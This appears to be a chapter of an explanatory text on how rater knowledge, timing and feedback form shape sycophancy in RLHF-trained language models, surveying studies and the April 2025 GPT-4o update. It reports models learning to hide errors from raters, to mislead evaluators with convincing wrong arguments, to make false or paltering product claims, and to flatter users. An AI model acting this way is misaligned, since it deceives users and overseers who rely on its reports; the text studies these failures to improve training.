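In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether existing labels favor answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd-workers' preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those features. It was correct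 on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points when the other features were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

A 6-point effect raises a 50% win rate to 56%, which is a bias of about 0.24 in log-odds. That is much weaker than the bias of 0.8 in the running example. By itself, it would reverse only pairs in which raters would otherwise have chosen the correct reply less than 56% of the time.

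The regression also does not distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two. They used an AI grader to assess whether each user's claim was valid and to score how strongly each answer validated it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values.

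The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more validating answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less validating answer was preferred.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

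Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. With ties excluded, the more validating answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures are close to the effect that Sharma and colleagues estimated, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not adjust them for other qualities of the answers.

Much of the preference for validation was deserved, because it appeared where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured validation most strongly on moral claims that the grader considered invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. They also point out that a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general even from well-judged labels, because agreeing responses usually win when most users in a dataset are right.

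### The rater's condition

Raters' judgments may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to stressful or distressing work shifts what raters reward. They call a sustained change like this a rater state shift. The shift becomes a confound when a label reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgment of the answers.

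In this model, the reward for an answer depends on the rater's state, and the labels reflect an average over the states in which people worked. Suppose rested raters choose the correct reply 60% of the time and strained raters choose it 40% of the time. If strained raters supply 70% of the labels, the correct reply wins only 46% of the time. This can happen even if the raters do not influence one another. Shared conditions can worsen the problem by correlating their errors, so that a thousand labels carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Checks of agreement between raters would miss this bias too.

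This is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is much less on people who rank answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could carry over when the same workers move between the two kinds of task, or could arise during ranking itself. They propose testing the hypothesis through five predictions, some of which can be checked only with data that developers alone hold.

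They also propose looking in models' answers for a style they call "survival level emotional authenticity", which combines features of wording and structure such as how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that these features measure the style reliably. Even then, finding the style in a model would be weak evidence, because rested raters who liked supportive answers could teach it too. A better test would follow the same raters as their workload changes, but public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw beforehand.

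### Work the rater cannot see

Even a well-informed, impartial and rested rater can mislabel answers when part of the model's work is hidden. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened based on what is visible, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief.

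In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. The probabilities here are invented. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried to install the software.

| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
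| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −1 |
| No attempt | 0 | Nothing | −1 |

If half of all installations succeed, an assistant that shows errors is worth 1 on average and one that hides them is worth 0.5. The rater estimates these values at 1 and 2.5, so training on the rater's labels teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater would value showing errors more only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

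A rater who is too suspicious causes a different error. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the rater takes this silence to mean that the assistant skipped the task, the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first error deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their main theorem covers cases in which the policy that looks best to raters is not the best one, and the best one does not look best. In these cases, compared with the best policy, the best-looking policy must lead raters to overestimate it more on average, give up real value to keep them from underestimating it, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it holds even with unlimited labels.

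Developers could partly correct for raters' limited view if they knew what raters infer from what they see. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a method that used the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the labels did not contain enough information to determine the value of the two cases separately. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated rater's. Some of what matters, such as the consequences of following advice, has not happened yet when the rater chooses.

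### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Limited time can have the same effect as a limited view, even when judges can see all the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS benchmark, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

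The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

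The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could refer to the passage. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after feedback training.

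| Task and reward | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval of the trained models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than if they had guessed between the two options. Random mistakes alone would not push the error rate above half, so the arguments must have misled them.

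Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models were trained, and they spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so the increase did not come from a few careless people. On the reading task, the trained models made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

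Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens but were cut to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding correct, and the policy could rarely learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original setup themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

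Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and got the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment.

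They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they removed the text again while keeping the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall with higher rewards, as it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or the reasoning step also seems to have affected whether accuracy fell as the reward rose.

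Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that widely used training software commonly shortens inputs and many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They left the passage out of the task-specific reward model's input to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Their paper did not mention this choice and presented the setup as standard practice.

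The dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce this result. The human measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from models trained this way. The reading-task measurements are best understood as evidence about training with a judge that cannot see the source, the condition Lang and colleagues analysed. The programming result is less affected. The training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

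### Expert raters

Experts should help when the error comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a panel of doctors would probably include fewer people who share a user's medical misconception than a panel of crowd-workers would. Expertise helps less when raters see only part of what happened. The rater in Lang and colleagues' model already reasons well, and a more skilled rater with the same empty log would still have to guess.

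Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience and still accepted many wrong answers. The study did not compare people of different skill levels, so it does not show how much better specialists would have done. It does suggest that more time alone is not enough. The task-specific reward model was trained on evaluations from people with no time limit, yet training with that reward raised the readers' error rate the most. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not check the arguments against it.

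With a fixed budget, a developer may therefore do better by giving ordinary raters the source, more time and tools for finding faults than by hiring experts who see only the answer. When the facts are specialised, raters need both subject knowledge and access to the source.

### Raters who did not write the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also label the answers than when independent raters do. If raters' tendency to favor answers they agree with is an important source of bias, it should be strongest when they wrote the prompt, because someone who states a misconception in a prompt usually believes it. Shapira and colleagues had not tested this conjecture.

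In the earlier example, the agreeing reply received 75% of the labels from people who held the misconception and 47% from a panel in which 30% held it, so replacing the authors with that panel would reverse the majority. If 90% of the panel held the misconception, the agreeing reply would still receive 71%. Independent raters would also make little difference if raters mainly wanted to be kind to the user, since a stranger can do that as easily as the author.

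Author-coupled labels also make the two causes hard to separate. When users on both sides of an issue label their own conversations, each favours the answer that matches their view. In the reward model's training data, agreement with the user is then preferred on both sides, just as it would be if raters liked flattery.

The preference datasets offer only weak evidence. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they showed the strongest preference for validating invalid moral claims. But across all claims the preference was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets also differ in their users, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters label the same answers.

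Independence does not guarantee accuracy either, so independent raters still need a way to check the facts. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers pairs of answers to 266 misconceptions that the workers had not written. One answer explained why the claim was false, and the other had been optimised to agree with it persuasively. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

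### AI raters

An AI rater doesn't get tired, can read a long source quickly and can apply written principles to every pair of responses. For Claude 2, Anthropic trained the reward model on people's judgments of helpfulness and an AI model's judgments of harmlessness. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the preferences of human raters, and they see this as support for feedback from rules or models.

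Instructions can improve an automated judge. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation they gave to Claude 2's reward model with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The reward model then chose truthful answers more often from a set written to be sycophantic. Without the exchange, it chose a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, even with 4,096 answers to choose from. A perfect judge would have done so for about 25%.

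Written principles can lead AI judges to favour answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn general values into marking criteria, then searched more than 3,600 values for ones likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic answers. The 20 they selected included empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A judge can interpret even these desirable-sounding values as reasons to defer to the user or soften a correction.

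The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO on criteria that emphasised one of these values, and compared it with the same model trained on criteria that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the model trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. When the values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Because the researchers deliberately looked for harmful values and used a single small model, the result shows that AI feedback can introduce this bias, but not how often it does.

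The same study's grader, which considered whether the user's claim was valid, matched experts' judgments of inappropriate agreement on 93% of 99 test items. An AI judge may therefore detect this error when told to check for it, even if it would reward the error when told to look only for support. Developers can rewrite such instructions much more easily than they can change the habits of a large group of people.

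An AI judge's factual errors are harder to fix with instructions. AI judges learn from much the same text as the models they evaluate, and Yao and colleagues found that even base models tend to favour an answer the user suggests. A judge that has learned a misconception may therefore mark a correction as false even when it follows its principles carefully. If one model labels every pair, it can repeat that mistake throughout the dataset.

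## Choosing when feedback is given

Even a well-informed rater can judge an answer too early. A shopper may thank an assistant for recommending a laptop, then discover a week later that the laptop lacks a port they need. Timing also matters because labels may describe the answers of a model that has since changed, and because raters may never learn which of their judgments were wrong.

### Judging before or after the consequences

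Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish between the foresight value of a conversation and its hindsight value:

foresight value = expected benefit, if the facts are as the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, if the facts are as a separate model of the world estimates

An assistant's answer affects both foresight value and hindsight value by changing what the user does next. It also changes what the user believes, and foresight value depends on the result the user expects. An assistant can therefore raise foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

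Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if it is the cheapest product that meets the shopper's requirement, between 0 and 1 if it meets the requirement but costs more, and −1 if it fails the requirement. Buying nothing scores 0. If a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it, buying nothing scores higher than buying any of them.

| Assistant's answer | Shopper's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
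|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "Option A has 8K" | Buys option A | 1 | −1 |

A rater who judges at the end of the conversation prefers the false answer, but would prefer the honest one if they judged after the television arrived.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them with a language model. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), this model generates the user's decision and its result, and the rater sees the result before choosing between two conversations. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the model does not need to see the assistant's answer, so a more persuasive answer cannot change its predictions.

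A systematic error in the simulation would still affect the reward. If an unlisted feature is present 40% of the time, buying the product in the hope that it has the feature is worth −0.2. If the simulation used 60% instead, the same purchase would be valued at 0.2, and training would favour answers that encourage it.

Liang and colleagues also prove that looking only N steps ahead adds an error of at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ) when a rater compares two conversations. Here γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in a step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound falls from 9 with no hindsight to 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with fifty. Looking further ahead does not correct an inaccurate simulation.

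Hindsight also makes individual labels noisier, because good advice can have bad results. Suppose one answer leads to a good result 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. A rater who sees one result from each, picks the answer with the better result and breaks ties at random will favour the better answer only 55% of the time. This noise averages out over many labels.

### Tests with simulated and human shoppers

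Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the assistant saw a table of three options with prices and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The user could not see the features and had to ask about them. The assistants were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the user, simulated the results and supplied the labels, with 10,000 training pairs for each kind of advice.

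With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit to users fell. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on shopping, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
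| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something unsuitable, since no other outcome scores below zero. Those users would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight still helped when the much smaller assistant model simulated the results, which suggests that the method can work even when the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. The restaurant and course experiments, which used Llama 3 8B, showed the same pattern.

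Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

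| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' initial ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the more useful one. The ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

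The people in this study evaluated the assistants but did not supply the training labels. They had no money at stake and saw only ten shopping scenarios in total. The researchers knew the true utility because they had written the requirements and product features themselves, but real advice can seldom be checked against such a clear standard. The assistants were also small models that are now several generations old.

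The experiments also do not separate the effect of timing from the effect of extra information. The result of the purchase revealed a fact already in the assistant's table, so a rater who could see the table could have caught the false claim beforehand. In that respect, hindsight is another way to deal with work the rater cannot see. Its practical advantage is that consequences can reveal an important fact that nobody thought to check.

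The benefits partly carried over to other tasks. After hindsight training only on shopping, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Hindsight training substantially improved the advice but left most of the model's sycophancy in place. Its answers shifted with the user's stated preference 68.5% of the time before training, 66.7% after hindsight training and 70.0% after training on immediate feedback.

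### What the assistant claimed and what it believed

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines what the models trained on immediate feedback had learned. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the group took the cheapest product and varied only what the assistant knew about the feature the user wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B said the product had that feature.

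| What the assistant knew | Before feedback training | After feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This is a simple case of amplification. The starting model sometimes falsely claimed that a product had a feature, and training made these false claims far more common, especially when the assistant had no information. Accuracy improved only for products that had the feature, where saying yes was correct.

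The researchers tested whether the model had become confused about the facts by asking it separate multiple-choice questions and taking the probability of each option as a measure of its belief. They calculated a "bullshit index", equal to one minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Feedback training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting its beliefs, rather than losing track of the truth. A developer who tested this model only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss the damage to its advice.

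Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits its risks. In a regression on users' results, a paltering answer was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before feedback training and 0.89 afterwards. The loss from unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. A fact-checker who looks only for false statements would miss paltering, which was the more harmful of the two after training.

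The evidence for these subtler categories is weaker. An AI judge identified them, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another little more than they would by chance. The increases were also much smaller outside the shopping scenarios, at about 8% to 10% for each category on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

### The GPT-4o update

A related problem occurred in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that the model had become much more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

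OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

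A small change in weights can have this effect even if no signal's ranking of the answers changes. Suppose a correcting answer scores 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer on the primary signal, but 0.8 lower in users' ratings. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the correcting answer leads by 0.37. If that share drops to 60%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.02, and training begins to reinforce agreement instead.

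OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they measured the same thing as the new reward. Before release, the company gave the update to a small group of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Tests on prepared questions also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

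The episode shows that immediate ratings can be mistaken for success in both training and testing, but not how much of the error came from their timing. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. The users who gave the ratings had also written the prompts, and the newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person does both. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture about author-coupled labels. If so, asking the same users a week later would fix only part of the problem.

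OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it reported that it had changed how it used feedback, was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, and paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a later signal than a thumbs-up, but a delayed measure corrects an error only if the error makes that measure worse, and people may come back because an assistant flatters them.

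### Asking users again

A developer could also ask people to rate the same answer twice, once when they receive it and again after they have acted on it. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that does this. It prompts the user for a rating after a conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping, then checks their Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. When one appears, it shows the original conversation and requests a new rating.

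Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their trust ratings for 40 conversations, lowering 32. They changed relevance ratings more often, lowering 36 and raising 18. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

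Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five ratings without reporting a correction for multiple comparisons. The tests appear to have compared participants rather than conversations, because all 29 changes in clarity were downward, and a test across conversations would have given a p-value far below the reported 0.068. More than two-thirds of the conversations concerned homework. A related email does not prove that the user acted on the advice, and nobody trained a model on the ratings. The study shows that developers could collect feedback this way, but it is too small to show how much delayed ratings generally differ from immediate ones.

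### Labels that describe an older model

ChatGPT users gave their thumbs ratings immediately, but they were at least rating the model they were using. In many training runs, the labels are both immediate and out of date, because the raters saw only the starting model's answers and the policy has since learned to give quite different ones. The reward model has to extrapolate to score these new answers.

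Suppose raters like some confidence in an answer but dislike too much. The starting model makes at most two confident claims per answer, so the raters see only the left side of this table. The reward model can learn only a fixed bonus per confident claim.

| Confident claims | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward model's score | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

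The bonus of 0.4 is about right for the answers in the labels. But training against it pushes the model towards six confident claims, and raters would like such an answer no better than one with no confident claims. More labels on the starting model's answers would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. If raters instead compared answers with four, five and six claims, the reward model would learn a penalty of 0.4 per claim. The raters in this example have no bias towards overconfidence, and the error comes entirely from applying their labels to answers unlike the ones they compared.

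Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no practical reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data. The best approximation for the starting model's answers generally differs from the best one for the current policy's answers, so even unlimited labels and training may not produce the best policy.

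As a remedy, Ackermann and colleagues reused the old labels but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If both answers in a pair have become three times as likely, the exact correction gives that pair nine times the weight. These weights can become extremely uneven for long answers, so they raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01. They also retrained the reward model in stages and penalized drift from the previous policy instead of from the starting model.

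On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%. A larger reward model stood in for human raters. A further comparison suggests that most of the gain came from moving the reference point of the penalty rather than from reweighting. In that run, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

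Reward models can also adapt without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adjusting the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO, which sped up training and improved results on a separate test. But these methods can only use the information in the old labels. If no rater saw an answer with six confident claims, reweighting cannot show how raters would judge one.

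### Collecting labels repeatedly

The direct solution is to ask raters about the new answers. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally distinguishes this repeated collection from training on a fixed dataset. In a fixed dataset, all the answers come from the starting model, and the learned reward has no influence on which answers raters see. With repeated collection, the policy trained on earlier labels produces the next answers for raters to compare.

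Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts on subjects from writing to science:

- Offline training collects every label on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model and the policy.
- Periodic training collects 25,600 labels at a time, retrains both models on all the labels so far, and uses the new policy to produce the next answers.
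- Online training updates both models after every 64 labels.
- A fourth version adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to online training and uses it to choose which answers to compare.

The last version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. This tenfold gain reflects a better choice of comparisons as well as fresher labels. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels.

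Frequent updates can also make training unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. These methods raise an answer's probability if its predicted chance of winning is above one half and lower it otherwise. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, which slightly biased each update towards raising the answer's probability.

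Their results do not show that fresh labels reduce bias in the raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated every human choice and also judged the final answers. If it had favoured agreement with users, a policy that learned this preference would have scored better. In the running example, raters with a bias of 0.8 towards agreement would have the same bias in every new round of labels. Collecting labels repeatedly corrects the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, so it could more efficiently teach the policy a bias that the raters share.

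It also changes which comparisons raters make. If a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time and a developer draws two answers independently, 42% of the pairs contain one agreement and one correction. At an agreement rate of 90%, that share falls to 18%, and at 99% to 2%. Raters therefore get fewer chances to vote against the error as it becomes more common. A developer could counter this by keeping older pairs or including a correcting answer in each pair.

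Concentrating feedback on uncertain cases does not solve this problem, because a reward model can be confident about a biased preference. *AERO* (2026) describes a system that sends pairs to a trusted labeller when several reward models disagree and labels the rest itself. It trains the policy on both sets of labels but never trains the reward models on their own labels, because that would gradually corrupt them. However, if the reward models all learned the same preference for agreeable answers, they would not disagree on the pairs it affected, and the system would not send those pairs to the trusted labeller.

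Independent checks are therefore still needed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

### Raters who learn how their judgments turned out

Simulated hindsight improves a label by showing the rater what happened next. Seeing outcomes could also improve the rater, because a person who repeatedly finds that confident answers were wrong may judge the next one more carefully, even before its result is known.

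Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked well, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for learning to make good intuitive judgments. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighting can meet both requirements, but predicting individual share prices cannot. They also warned that people may feel just as confident when neither requirement is met, so a rater's confidence is not good evidence of accuracy.

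Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "wicked" if their feedback is misleading. One of his examples is a physician who seemed very good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined their tongues with unwashed hands and was probably infecting them himself, but each new case made him more confident in his method.

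An assistant's advice can create the same trap. Suppose the assistant wrongly agrees with a user that a colleague is hostile. The user becomes cold towards the colleague, who becomes cold in return, and the user then rates the original answer as perceptive.

People also tend to see the results of only the choice they made. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so feedback would correct an answer that wrongly encouraged a purchase but could miss one that wrongly discouraged it. Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out in 1978 that missing results like these make it hard to learn from experience. Such feedback could make an overly optimistic assistant overly cautious.

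How well outcomes can teach raters depends on the question:

| Question | When a result appears | What can hide an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program work? | Seconds | The tests may miss a fault |
| Does this television have 8K? | Days | A shopper who buys nothing sees no result |
| Should I change jobs? | Months or years | Luck, and no view of the job not chosen |
| Was I right in this argument? | Perhaps never | The advice affects how the other person behaves |

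Luck alone can make learning from experience impractical. If good career advice succeeds 60% of the time and poor advice 50%, a rater would need to see about 200 results from each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Developers could speed this up by pooling outcomes and giving raters summaries, such as how often the answers they preferred on a topic proved correct. Telling raters only how often they matched other raters would be quick and clear, but it would reward them for sharing the majority's bias.

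There is little direct evidence that outcome feedback improves the people who label AI answers. Participants in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study gave some examples of learning. One said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the assistant affirmed them, and decided to take its praise less seriously. But participants' reported agreement with the assistant's answers stayed high throughout the two weeks. Neither this study nor the shopping study tested whether seeing outcomes helped people judge later answers. To find out, a developer could show outcomes to a randomly chosen half of its raters, then compare the two groups' labels on new pairs of answers whose outcomes neither group had seen.

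## Choosing the form of the feedback

A preference label records which reply a rater chose, but not why. A developer could instead ask the rater to score the reply, mark false sentences or list faults. Each form of feedback exposes some errors and misses others.

| Form | What the rater does | What training uses | Error it addresses | Error it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | The difference in reward between them | Some raters are stricter than others | Flattery or confidence sways the choice |
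| Numerical rating | Scores one answer, often from 1 to 7 | A target score for that answer | The better of two bad answers looks good | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Separate scores | Scores accuracy, politeness and so on | A weighted sum of the scores | Style outweighs accuracy in an overall verdict | One strong impression colours every score |
| Marks on passages | Highlights false or irrelevant text | A reward after each sentence or phrase | A good answer hides a false sentence | The rater believes the false sentence |
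| Marks on steps | Judges each step of the reasoning | The probability that each step is correct | Bad reasoning reaches the right answer | A wrong step looks plausible |
| Written criticism | Explains what is wrong | A corrected answer, or examples for training a critic | Nobody listed the fault in advance | The critic invents a fault |
| Rubric | Writes or applies a checklist | The weighted share of criteria met | Raters apply different standards | The fault is not on the list |

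### Choices and ratings

A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict the score itself, so it can learn that both answers in a pair are poor. But if one rater scores everything two points higher than another, the answers the generous rater happens to see will look better, an error that pairwise choice cancels.

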